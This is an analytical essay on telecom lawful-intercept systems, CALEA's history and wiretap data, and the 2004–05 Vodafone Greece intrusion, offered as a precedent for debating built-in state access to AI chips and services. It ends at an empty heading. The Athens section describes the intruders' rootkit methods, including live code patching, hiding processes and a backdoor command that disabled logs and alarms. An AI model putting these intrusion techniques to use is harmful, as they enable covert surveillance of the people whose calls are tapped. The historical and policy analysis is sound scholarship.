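# Lawful-intercept mandates in telecommunications as a precedent for built-in state access to AI

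## How lawful interception works and what the argument about AI claims

In lawful interception, a state agency with legal authority taps communications through equipment in the carrier's own network. Most countries require telephone and internet companies to install this equipment before any interception order arrives. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) imposes this duty. Outsiders have broken into some of these systems, including the intruders who tapped Vodafone Greece in 2004–05 and the Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whose break-ins at US carriers came to light in 2024.

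Researchers and governments are now considering comparable access to AI services, the trained models behind them, and the chips that do the computing. One objection is that this kind of access has already been tried in telephone networks, and people who should not have had it obtained it. Judging that objection requires knowing what an intercept system consists of and who can operate it.

### From the order to the screen

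Phone tapping used to be done by hand and required only alligator clips on a wire at the local exchange, according to the security researcher Landau (2024) in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*. The clips did not work for forwarded calls or mobile phones, so tapping moved into software.

*TS 33.127 V19.5.0* (2025) describes the modern design for lawful interception in mobile networks. It is published by 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that sets the technical rules for mobile phones. National law determines which parts of it each carrier must implement. Suppose a judge lets the police tap one mobile number for thirty days.

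The order goes to the carrier electronically or by hand. It specifies the number to intercept, the services to cover and where to deliver the results, and it states whether the police want the content of calls, the data about them, or both. A reference code links everything the carrier later sends to the order.

At the carrier, the order goes to the administration function, which switches taps on and off. It keeps the master record of every order, works out which network equipment has to act, sends that equipment the target's number, and ends the tap when the order expires. The standard assumes that the central part of the administration function runs on dedicated machines, open only to carrier staff specifically authorized to handle interception. Because the administration function directs every tap and also issues the digital certificates that the other components use to authenticate one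 another, whoever controls it controls the whole intercept system.

3GPP also requires the components to be able to log each time someone adds, changes, deletes or retrieves a tap or a delivery address. Logging must be on by default and the records must be safe from tampering, but the carrier chooses which events to log and how long to keep the records. The requirement is recent; the previous release's text, 3GPP's *LI security and deployment considerations*, has no logging clause. A draft of further security requirements, 3GPP's *TS 33.129-1 V0.0.10* (2026), has a heading for mandatory alarms when someone disables the logs.

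The point of interception is a function inside the switch or attached to it. When the target makes a call, this function copies the traffic and forwards the copy without interrupting the call. In a 5G network, the equipment that sets up a data session detects the target and instructs the equipment that carries the traffic what to copy. Information may pass from the network into the interception point but never back, so an engineer who maintains the switch cannot see whom the police are tapping. This secrecy is sensible, but it would also hide an unlawful tap from the engineer.

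From there the copies go to the delivery function, which puts them into a standard format and sends them to the agency. If two agencies are intercepting the same person's communications, the 3GPP rules on handover require the carrier to be able to keep their taps strictly separate. The copies arrive at the agency's monitoring facility, where an investigator listens to the call or reads the data. The architecture standard excludes this facility from its scope. The carrier's equipment cannot control what the agency stores, who searches it and for how long.

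### Content, call records and the list of targets

Content is what people say or send, while call records are data about who contacted whom, when and from where. The standards call the live version of these records "intercept-related information". Rizzo's overview, *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (2022), shows them leaving the network through a separate delivery function from the content. The distinction between the two is sometimes unclear. Landau gives the example of digits a caller enters after the call connects. They count as call data if they are another phone number, but as content if they are an instruction to a bank.

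An intercept system also creates a list of everyone under surveillance, which 3GPP calls the most sensitive information in the system. A carrier can load the full list into every interception point, so that each one is ready the moment a target's phone connects. This is the simplest option but, according to the 3GPP standard, arguably the riskiest, because a break-in at any single point exposes every name.

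The alternative is to keep the list in the administration function and have the interception points query it whenever a phone registers. The reply may then arrive too late for the tap to catch the first events. To avoid this gap, the carrier must either delay registration for all its customers or briefly hold everyone's events until the reply arrives. Most countries' laws require complete interception, which gives carriers a reason to accept the other, riskier design.

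### Mandates, gatekeepers and direct access

A disclosure order makes a company hand over what it already has, such as last month's bills or stored messages. A capability mandate makes it build and keep the means of giving the state access, whether or not an order ever comes. The difference matters for security because only the mandate changes the network, adding a working access feature that is there even when nobody is under investigation. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who has studied wiretap equipment, made this point in written testimony to Congress in April 2025. In the passage Alec Muffett quotes, Blaze asks that the law at least require the feature to be off by default, instead of live in facilities with no active taps.

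In practice the distinction can be unclear. The July 2026 edition of the architecture standard from ETSI, the European standards body, requires that a carrier's charging function, which produces bills, also be able to report a target's chargeable events, along with the target's location. The carrier would have had much of this information anyway, but the mandate makes it available to the authorities as a feed.

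In the thirty-day tap described above, the police can ask for the tap, but only the carrier can switch it on. A company lawyer who finds a wrong number or a missing signature can send the order back. Under direct access, the arrangement in Russia's SORM system, the agency itself uses the access point, and no outside party has to see an order. The equipment in the switch may be identical, but the administration function has moved from the carrier's premises to the agency's control.

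A company can also be the official gatekeeper without reviewing the requests it receives. Landau observes that automation has largely taken people out of the process, and that breaking into a computer system is easier than finding and corrupting an employee. Some US carriers also now deal with the agencies through intermediary companies. If a carrier's machines fulfill every well-formed request, the arrangement differs little from direct access, except perhaps that it leaves a record of what happened.

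### The argument in steps

The case against built-in access to AI borrows from a long dispute over wiretaps. Set out in order, it runs:

1. An access point, meaning the feature built to meet a capability mandate, works for whoever controls it.
2. It gathers valuable data, or power over a system, in one place.
3. Legal limits on its use are not technical limits.
4. So someone would also capture the access points built into AI systems, or into the computing hardware they run on.

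"Capture" here means use of an access point by someone, or for a purpose, that the mandate did not provide for.

An access point works for whoever controls it, almost by definition. The interception point copies calls for any number that arrives from the administration function, and nothing in the number shows whether a judge approved the tap. Landau calls a wiretap function in a switch an "architected security breach". The dispute is over how hard it is to gain control. Certificates and isolated machines make it harder, but when US regulators extended CALEA to internet telephony, Landau, Blaze and Steve Bellovin argued that phone companies have little incentive to secure wiretap software. The companies do not need it for their own business and are unlikely to pay for a highly secure version. They also argued that few friendly outsiders can inspect the software, and that criminals and spies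 who find a hole will keep quiet. Blaze's 2025 testimony, in a passage reproduced in Schneier's *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025), adds that the networks around the taps have changed so much in three decades that breaking into them is now little different from any other data breach.

Some people accept the danger and still want to keep the access. In Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*, John Ackerly, who managed technology policy in George W. Bush's White House, argues that the great majority of wiretap requests serve public safety and that the answer is much tighter security standards. The same article quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who says hostile states are systematically targeting wiretap systems and successfully exploiting them. The two views differ on whether hostile states gain control of these systems because of bad engineering,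 which money and rules could improve, or because built-in access exists at all.

The list of interception targets is the clearest example of valuable information gathered in one place. A foreign intelligence service that reads it learns which of its agents the host country has found and, as Landau stresses, which remain unknown. An access point in an AI system might concentrate users' conversations or the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it.

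Built-in access might also concentrate power without collecting any data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip as a hardware off-switch. The switch would carry no conversations, but whoever controlled it could stop other people's computing. Other designs would gather limited data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses features in AI chips that would report the chip's location or the amount of computation in a training run, while keeping the model itself private. The premise that built-in access concentrates power is much weaker for these features.

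Legal limits on interception also depend on how the system is configured. The thirty-day limit in the example is a setting in the system, and someone with the right credentials could enter a different number or leave the wiretap running. O'Gara and colleagues, who want more research on chip mechanisms, similarly concede that without careful implementation these mechanisms could give governments a way to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

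Some limits could still be built into the hardware instead of resting on law alone. *Embedded Off-Switches* raises the possibility of a chip that would run only after several parties had given cryptographic consent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If such a scheme worked, the premise about legal limits would not hold for it, at least for any one government acting alone. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*, the versions that spread the power to disable chips across several jurisdictions are still concepts without a detailed design.

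The argument about AI is a prediction by analogy with telephones, and it can be made in stronger or weaker forms. It is easy to believe that someone would eventually capture an AI access point. Showing that most access points would be captured, or that the harm would outweigh the intended benefit of access, takes far more evidence. That evidence would include how many intercept systems have run for years without capture. Secrecy could make any estimate of that number too high or too low, because successful spies conceal their work and agencies rarely describe taps that went as planned.

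The analogy is also sometimes applied too broadly. *SaltTyphoon Hackers Exploit ‘Backdoor’ Installed by Congress*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy, extends the lesson of CALEA to laws that make AI companies disclose how their models work, arguing that attackers could use the details. Perhaps they could, but a duty to disclose doesn't add a channel that attackers could take over, so the wiretap record offers little evidence about the risks of disclosure.

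### Domestic and foreign capture

Capture is domestic when the state's own agencies or insiders do it, such as when an intelligence service uses a crime-fighting law to listen to the opposition or an officer taps a former spouse. It is foreign when another state does it. Drift that occurs because a legislature later widens the list of permitted purposes is neither kind of capture, since the new uses follow the mandate as it then stands, even if people who accepted the original law dislike them.

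The distinction matters because each threat requires different defences. A foreign service first has to get in, by breaking into the network or recruiting someone who works there, so authentication, encryption and prompt repair of software flaws all help protect against it. None of these stops an agency that already holds valid credentials. Protection against that agency comes from a gatekeeper who can refuse access, logs the agency cannot edit, and a court or inspector who reads those logs.

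Protecting an intercept system against one kind of capture, foreign or domestic, can even make the other more likely. If carrier staff never learn who the targets are, a foreign service has fewer people to bribe, but the carrier can't object to an improper tap. Evidence of foreign capture is therefore poor evidence about domestic capture, and vice versa.

### Four questions for every case

1. *Who was meant to use the access, and on whose authority?* Without an answer there is no way to tell capture from ordinary use. Under direct access in particular, surveillance that looks abusive from abroad may be exactly what the domestic law provides for.

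2. *Who used it in fact?* An intruder inside a carrier's network may have read customer files and never touched the intercept system. Reports of a breach often establish that someone could have reached an access point, which is weaker than showing that they used it.

3. *Would they have got as much without the mandate?* Carriers hold billing data for their own reasons, and a skilled intruder who controls a switch might manage to copy calls without a ready-made function for it. The more an attacker could have taken anyway, the less the case counts against the mandate. This will matter for AI services too, since many of them already store their users' conversations.

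4. *Which safeguard was missing or failed?* If the operator had left out something cheap and well known, such as logging, the case supports better engineering at least as strongly as it supports having no access point. A capture that succeeded against competent defences would be much harder for supporters of built-in access to explain away.

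## CALEA, the US law that made networks ready for wiretaps

For twenty-five years before CALEA, American police tapped telephones without any law on how phone companies should design their equipment. A 1968 statute, usually called Title III, covered wiretaps in criminal cases, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covered those for foreign intelligence. Once a judge granted an order, investigators connected their equipment to the pair of wires running from the exchange to the suspect's phone, sometimes with the carrier's help. Those wires stayed essentially the same for half a century, as Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2013) observe in *Going Bright*, so the tapping equipment hardly had to change.

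By the early 1990s the old wiretapping method no longer worked for every call. ISDN, an early kind of digital phone line, carried coded signals that required far more sophisticated equipment to record. Mobile phones used a radio link instead of wires. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 had also turned one national monopoly into many carriers and equipment makers, each introducing new services.

The FBI first proposed a law requiring wiretap-ready networks in 1992, under the name "Digital Telephony." According to *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (Landau, 2005), the proposal would have given the Attorney General a role in setting design standards for ordinary telephone equipment. Industry and civil-liberties groups opposed it, and no one in Congress would sponsor it. In 1994 the FBI tried again with a bill that included $500 million to help carriers convert old switches, and Congress enacted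 it that October.

### What the act requires

The core of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) is section 103, which lists four things a carrier's network must be able to do:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications quickly, so that the government can intercept them, and nobody else's, under a court order or other lawful authorization.
2. Isolate that subscriber's call records in the same way, as far as the carrier can reasonably obtain them.
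3. Deliver both in a form that the agency can send on to its own premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and keeping the tap secret.

An order for call records alone does not entitle the police to the subscriber's location, beyond what the phone number reveals. Agencies may not dictate a particular design or forbid a carrier from introducing a new feature. The Attorney General must publish estimates of how many taps agencies will want to run at once, and carriers must have the capacity to run that many. Congress gave the industry four years, until October 1998, to comply with section 103.

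The act also requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. If the customer encrypts a message with a key the carrier never had, the police receive an encrypted copy that they cannot read.

Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that a tap inside its switching premises can be started only with a court order or similar legal authority, and only when one of its own staff steps in to activate it. On paper, this rules out direct access. Taken literally, it is also a demanding security rule, because a carrier breaks it if a hacker switches on its taps. But the section is a single sentence that does not mention passwords, logs or testing, and it leaves the details to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC ruled in January 2025 that section 105 obliges carriers to take security measures.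 Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025) reports that the FCC reversed itself that November.

Section 103 does not apply to "information services". The definition covers offering the ability to generate, store, process or retrieve information through telecommunications, and it expressly includes electronic publishing and messaging software. An AI chatbot would probably count as an information service under that definition, so a government that wanted built-in access to one would need a different law.

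The $500 million was for equipment already in place. If a carrier had installed a switch by January 1, 1995 and the Attorney General did not pay to convert it, the switch counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers normally paid to make newer equipment compliant, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. Landau writes that the fund was far too small for the conversions and that several court fights followed. More than a decade after the act passed, the FBI was still buying upgrades. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* describes a November 2005 contract under which the FBI paid Verizon for each switch it activated. The price is redacted in the published audit.

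### The fight over standards and the move to the internet

Congress left the technical details to industry. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard, and anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a different one. *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), by the US telecommunications standards committee TR45, quotes the three aims Congress was trying to balance: a narrow capability for authorized intercepts, privacy, and room for new services. Keeping intruders out of the intercept system is not listed separately, although it could come under privacy.

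According to Bellovin and colleagues, the resulting standard pleased no one. Civil-liberties groups wanted more privacy protection, carriers wanted clearer requirements and the police wanted more data, and the lawsuits went on until about 2002. Security got less attention. In 1997 the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups had asked the government not to implement the act until industry had settled its security procedures, but the work went ahead. Landau reports that the resulting standard for switches did not require anyone to prove their identity before reaching the channels that carry intercepted calls and call records. Identity checks are among the most basic computer security measures, so their absence is better evidence of careless design than of a risk inherent in wiretapping.

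In 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, assured Congress that the act covered telephony and would not extend to the internet. In 2003 the FBI began pressing to include phone calls made over the internet. Two years later the FCC agreed and extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that can connect to the ordinary phone network.

The act's definitions gave the FCC a basis for this. The FCC may treat a company that transmits or switches communications as a telecommunications carrier if it finds that the service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and that including it is in the public interest. The act excludes information services, but it exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide those services. A company could therefore be a carrier for the broadband line it sells and exempt for the email account that comes with it. Opponents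 thought this made the exclusion meaningless, since Landau reads it as referring to the internet. They sued, and in 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC by two votes to one, with the dissenting judge, by Landau's account, telling the other two to read the law.

The extension was rule-making, not domestic capture. A regulator acted in public, under a power that Congress had written into the act, and the losing side got a hearing in court. Each tap still needed lawful authorization and a carrier employee to switch it on. Freeh's assurance was testimony, not part of the mandate, but it is the best argument on the other side, since anyone in Congress who relied on it ended up with a broader law than they thought they were voting for. The extension would still count as rule-making even if the dissenting judge had the better reading of the act.

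The FCC applied CALEA to broadband in 2005, nine years after Congress last amended the act, so the mandate grew considerably without another vote. The extension also added access points to networks that had none, which gave foreign intruders more places to try to break in. Anyone who judges a proposed mandate by its initial scope is probably underestimating it.

Since 2010 the FBI has wanted to extend CALEA to internet communication services generally. By early 2013 it had produced no bill, and Bellovin and colleagues could not tell exactly what it was asking for. Schneier, in *The Problems with CALEA-II*, predicted that such a law would make American products less secure, create a foreign industry in safer ones and do little to hinder real criminals. The extension would also be technically difficult, because many newer services send data directly between users' devices and have no central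 switch in which to put a tap. CALEA worked for telephones because a small number of carriers ran large central switches. The kind of internet telephony that the FCC brought under the law was still fairly easy to tap because the customer connected from a known place.

### What the wiretaps produce

The case for CALEA is that judges keep approving wiretaps, most of which would be difficult or impossible with the old equipment. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorized that year, split almost evenly between federal and state judges. About 94 percent specified no location, typically because the target was a mobile phone, which has no pair of wires to tap. Drugs were the most serious offense in 51 percent of applications, and homicide and assault in about 6 percent. By the end of the year, wiretaps that finished in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests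 and 503 convictions. Because convictions take time, prosecutors also reported 1,217 convictions from earlier years' wiretaps.

| US wiretaps under criminal law, 2025 | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 873 | 862 |
| Change from 2024 | −32% | −14% |
| Encountered encryption | 296 | 229 |
| Investigators could not decrypt | 269 | 217 |

These figures are a rough guide to the law's value. They include hidden microphones, which need no help from a carrier, and leave out all interceptions under FISA, which would interest a foreign spy most. They also don't separate the cases that a wiretap decided from those that other evidence would have won anyway. Investigators presumably think wiretaps are worth their average cost of nearly $93,000 each, but that is weaker evidence of their value than a count of the cases they solved.

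The number of wiretaps has fallen by 58 percent since 2015, when judges authorized 4,148. At least the latest drop has administrative causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security blamed government shutdowns, staff losses and changed priorities. The decline therefore does not prove that the police no longer need wiretaps or that technology has defeated them.

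The FBI worries that it is "going dark", meaning that it can get an order to intercept a conversation but can't obtain it. Its general counsel made this argument in February 2011 at a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Crime, Terrorism, and Homeland Security. The FBI attributes the problem to encryption, services without a central switch, and providers based abroad.

For years, the courts' figures made warnings about encryption look exaggerated. Landau's *Under the Radar* (2014) found that between 2000 and 2011 encryption defeated investigators in only one of the state wiretaps in which it was reported. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that state investigators encountered encryption in seven cases in 2015, down from 22 the year before. In 2025, however, investigators encountered encryption in 525 federal and state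 wiretaps and failed to read the messages in 486 of them, or 28 percent of all wiretaps judges authorized. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors had not yet filed reports on 329 of the wiretaps and investigators may not seek an order when they expect encryption.

The FBI was right about the trend, even if it was early. It is less clear whether a broader CALEA would help. The act already gives police the encrypted copy. Giving them a readable one would mean changing the rule on decryption so that providers had to keep a key to their customers' messages. Many investigators also have more information than they did in 1994. Bellovin and colleagues call the present both the best and the worst of times for wiretapping, since phones now produce records of contacts and locations that police once had to collect by following people.

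*Going Bright* proposes that police instead break into the suspect's own device, using flaws already in its software. In 2012 the FBI asked for $15 million for a center working on interception problems of this sort. This approach weakens nobody else's phone and adds no access point to the network. It is difficult because the tool must work on one particular device without alerting its owner or damaging anything, and it depends on flaws that the manufacturer has not repaired. *Going Bright* concedes that the approach carries policy risks, but argues that the flaws exist whether or not the police use them. If that is right, police can get some of what a capability mandate provides without one, though it costs more per suspect.

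### The early warnings

Critics warned about CALEA's security from the start, citing different kinds of evidence. At a House hearing in 1994, David Farber, later the FCC's chief technologist, argued that telephone software was already enormous and that rewriting its most complicated parts in a hurry could make the whole network less reliable. He was worried mainly about breakdowns and much less about spying.

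In the 1980s phone companies kept databases of every tap at a few work centers in each city, and a hacker named Kevin Poulsen got into the ones at Pacific Bell. Lists of wiretap targets were evidently exposed before any law required carriers to build taps into their switches, so CALEA did not create the danger from intruders. Landau argues that CALEA increased it, because carriers now store interception orders more centrally and the rules allow them to deliver intercepted calls over the internet instead of the leased lines they once used, which were much easier to secure.

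In October 1999, wiretapping came up in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards of the internet. The debate lasted four months and ran to thousands of messages, according to a press report quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a collection from an internet research center. In May 2000, the IETF announced in a memo, RFC 2804, that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards (IETF, 2000). It reasoned that wiretap laws differ from country to country, and that a worldwide standards body is the wrong place to implement any one of them. It also wanted the security properties of internet connections to be as well known as possible, which is hard to achieve if the connections can be secretly tapped. The memo adds that experience shows someone will eventually exploit any vulnerability in a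 security system. This was the considered opinion of experienced engineers, who had not tested any wiretap equipment.

Despite the refusal, Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, later published its own design for intercepting internet traffic in the same series of documents. A note referred readers to RFC 2804 for why it was a vendor's design and not a standard. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, examined Cisco's public specifications for internet wiretapping and found several security problems, including one that let unauthorized people intercept communications. Cross examined a real design, but flaws in a specification do not show that anyone has broken in.

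When the FCC extended the act, Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and their co-authors objected, using the argument about incentives already described. They also pointed out that attackers had broken into computers at the Defense Department and the Justice Department, which had better reasons than a small internet telephone company to keep them out. In *Going Bright*, some of the same researchers responded to the objection that a skilled intruder does not need an intercept system, because switches have other remote connections for testing and repairs. They accept that someone could tap calls that way. But engineers design maintenance connections to log activity, and using one tends to cause other visible changes in the switch, whereas CALEA requires taps that ordinary staff can't see. On this view, the mandate helps an intruder mainly by hiding the tap. This argument seems to deserve more weight than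 the general claim that extra software means extra bugs, because it identifies something an attacker could not easily get without the mandate.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Blaze, studied the wiretap technology itself. In 2005 they showed that the target of a tap could make some older systems log the wrong dialed numbers or register a call as over while he was still talking. In 2009 they examined the standards behind most CALEA wiretaps and found that a target could interfere with what the police recorded there too. Blaze knew of no criminals doing this, but he complained that the government had mandated these protocols in virtually every American switch before anyone had done a meaningful security analysis. Some of the upgrades the FBI was paying for may have had the same problem, because they kept features for compatibility with older equipment. Blaze saw no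 sign in the Justice Department's audit that anyone had tested for it.

The Pennsylvania results are the most solid of the early technical findings, but people sometimes overstate them. They concern suspects who evade a lawful tap. A suspect who spoils the recording of his own calls does not gain access to anyone else's, so the studies are not evidence of capture. They do suggest that the standards' writers gave little thought to opponents of any kind.

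Landau got the same impression from a 2011 meeting at the FCC, after asking officials whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modeling, the routine exercise of working out who might attack a system and how. The officials did not understand the question for most of the meeting, and near the end they said they had never thought about it. In April 2025, in the testimony that Muffett quotes, Blaze was still asking Congress to add rigorous, continuing security tests to the act.

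### Every switch the NSA tested

In January 2013, Bellovin and colleagues wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) had tested CALEA-compliant switches intended for the Department of Defense and found vulnerabilities "in the CALEA implementation in every single switch examined".

Their footnote cites *The Large Immortal Machine and the Ticking Time Bomb* (2013) by Landau, one of the four co-authors. Landau explained in 2024 that the information came from a conversation in 2011, some time after the FCC meeting, with Dickie George, a former technical director for information assurance at the NSA. George said that several large manufacturers had submitted CALEA switches for testing, as they had to do before the Defense Department could use them, and that the NSA had found security problems with every one.

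The claim therefore rests on one man's spoken account to one researcher, who was already a critic of the law. It is still worth taking seriously. *Under the Radar* identifies George as technical director of the NSA directorate that protected communications, so he was in a position to know, and he had no obvious motive to embarrass American manufacturers. But no published test report supports the claim, and the 2013 wording places the flaws in the wiretap function, while Landau's later account places them in the switches. The difference matters because, although the conversation was about CALEA, a flaw in a switch need not involve its wiretap function.

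Neither version gives the number of switches, how serious the flaws were, or whether any of them would have let an outsider start a tap. The manufacturers may have fixed the flaws before delivery, which is part of the purpose of such tests, though switches that never went to the Defense Department might have kept them. Neither version compares these flaws with those in the rest of the software, either. Testers as good as the NSA's would probably find something wrong with almost any product that complicated, so it is less surprising than it sounds that every switch they tested had flaws. George's account is good reason to think that manufacturers sold wiretap-ready switches with security holes in them, but it doesn't show how much of the weakness came from the mandate.

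## The tapping of Vodafone Greece, 2004–05

The flaws that George described turned up in tests, before the Defense Department used the switches. In Greece, unknown intruders took over the wiretap function of a working mobile network and used it to spy on the government. From August 2004 to March 2005, they tapped the phones of about 100 customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, including the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis.

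*The Athens Affair* (July 2007), by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the fullest technical account. It is based mainly on hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, which they obtained through a freedom of information request.

### From the first prepaid phones to the failed text messages

Vodafone's exchanges used AXE switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. In early 2003 Vodafone upgraded them to a software release that included Ericsson's tapping function. In June 2004 someone began registering prepaid mobile phones, five by June 9 and nine more on August 4. These fourteen "shadow phones" were to receive the tapped calls. Between August 4 and 10 the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges, and by August 11, two days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, they had entered the numbers they wanted to tap.

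The targets included Karamanlis's wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Whenever a target made or took a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to a shadow phone, along with a text message giving the location and other details. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many of the calls the intruders heard or kept.

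Some of the software disappeared on September 28, after the Paralympics, and new software replaced it less than a week later, according to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), which draws on a report by ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy. In late October the intruders added a fourth exchange. They tapped only two test numbers there and no real targets, but this exchange exposed them.

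On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software, and the update interfered with text messages from another carrier's customers. The exchange automatically sent a failure report. Vodafone took the problem for an odd but fairly harmless fault and asked Ericsson to investigate.

Each exchange regularly saved a copy of all its programs and data, called a dump. Ericsson's engineers found two areas of memory in the dumps that contained the tapped phone numbers, and then found the programs that used them. The engineers had only the machine code, so they reconstructed an approximation of the original program, about 6,500 lines long.

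Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on March 4. Vodafone isolated it on March 7, and the next day its chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered technicians to remove it. He informed the government on March 10. The public learned of the tapping only in February 2006, when ministers held a press conference.

### A tapping function without its administration system

Ericsson divided lawful interception between two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), inside the exchange, was the interception point, and the interception management system (IMS) was the administration function. The IMS kept a list of requests, and the RES kept a list of live taps. A tap with no matching request was a good sign that someone had started it without authority.

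Vodafone received the RES with the 2003 upgrade but had not bought the optional interception package that included the IMS. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no screen to show the taps and no list of requests to check them against. Its staff presumably saw no reason to look for taps, since as far as they knew the network did no tapping.

| | Lawful tap with both parts installed | Tap in Athens |
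|---|---|---|
| Who enters the number | Carrier's operator, in the IMS | Intruder, through a back door |
| Where the number is stored | IMS list and the exchange's official register | Hidden memory inside the rogue software |
| What copies the call | RES | RES |
| Where the copy goes | Police line | Prepaid shadow phone |
| Records for an auditor | Two lists to compare | None |

The intruders altered the exchange's software while it was running so that they could start the RES without the IMS. Ericsson had made such changes possible because restarting an exchange cuts off calls and blocks access to emergency services. The AXE software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with spare memory for corrections. To patch a block, an engineer replaces one instruction with a jump to new instructions in the spare memory. The intruders patched 29 blocks this way, and the exchange then started taps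 directly.

To hide their software, the intruders changed the command that lists running programs so that it left out the ones connected with interception. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders also falsified the checksums, the codes technicians use to confirm that nobody has altered a block. To get back in, an intruder typed an innocuous command followed by six spaces. This turned off the exchange's transaction log and the alarm that would have reported that the log was off, and gave access to the interception commands. Software that hides itself like this is called a rootkit, and Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a special-purpose system such as a telephone switch.

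The Intercept probably overstates the case when it describes the absence of the IMS as the opening the intruders needed. An audit compares the IMS's requests with the taps on the exchange's official register, and the intruders kept their numbers off that register, so the two lists might well have matched even if Vodafone had owned the IMS. Koronias told investigators that the rogue software worked whether or not the lawful interception system was active. He had a company to defend, but the design of the code fits his account. The IMS might still have helped indirectly, because Vodafone would have needed staff who knew what interception looked like and had a reason to check on it.

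### The lost evidence and the fines

Removing the software at once was probably Vodafone's most damaging mistake. Investigators could have located the shadow phones from their radio signals while they were still in use. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that shutting down the software almost certainly warned the culprits. But in their timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after March 4, the day Ericsson reported its discovery and three days before Vodafone isolated the code. This may mean nothing, because the phones were there mainly to receive calls, or it may mean that someone who knew about Ericsson's report tipped off the intruders.

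Other evidence was also lost. The exchanges' transaction logs might have shown the installation, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because it wanted the storage space for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, it upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchange management system, which wiped the access logs. The company had kept no backups, against its own policy. It also destroyed the visitors' books covering the January update when their six-month retention period ran out. A state report had found that the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed was carrying a visitor's badge.

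The police did little better. Apparently worried about disrupting the network, they did not seize the equipment, and relied on interviews and on what Vodafone chose to give them. A company and a police force that had never seen such a break-in could have made all these mistakes without intending a cover-up, but the mistakes made it much harder to identify the intruders.

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network adequately. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the number of tapped customers at 106. EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* reports that the company called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and intended to challenge it before the Council of State, a high court. Belic (2007) reports in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* that the telecoms regulator imposed a second fine, of €19.1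 million, in October 2007 for breaking privacy rules. Vodafone may not have paid the announced amounts in full.

Prevelakis and Spinellis doubt that punishing carriers helps, arguing that it encourages companies to hide break-ins and turns them against the police. They prefer an approach like aviation safety, where agencies watch manufacturers and airlines closely before anything goes wrong. But before anyone had fined it, Vodafone informed the prime minister's office instead of going directly to the police or ADAE.

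### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

Costas Tsalikidis, the 38-year-old engineer in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece, died on March 9, 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the software removed. His mother found him hanged in his apartment. His job included accepting new software from Ericsson, and about a month before his death he told his fiancée that leaving Vodafone was a matter of life and death. In 2006 a prosecutor closed the first inquiry after finding no sign of a crime against him, but stated that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping.

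In 2012 prosecutors reopened the case and had the body exhumed because of new expert reports commissioned by the family. Pathologists found a broken bone in the neck, which is consistent with strangulation, but they could not tell whether it had broken before or after death. Two of the three coroners concluded that the cause of death was unclear. In 2014 the prosecutor closed the case again without discussing these findings.

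The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the family in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), holding that Greece had violated the right to life by failing to investigate Tsalikidis's death effectively. The court considered only the second inquiry, because the complaint about the first came too late. It described the evidence as inconclusive, with suicide only one possible explanation. It did not find that anyone had killed Tsalikidis, and the family had not accused the Greek state of doing so. The court awarded the relatives €50,000 plus costs, according to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*.

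Some people believe that Tsalikidis helped the intruders, and others that he discovered them. A later prosecutor's report asserts that he knew about the rogue software, but neither the 2007 study nor the judgment establishes that he was involved.

### The evidence against the United States

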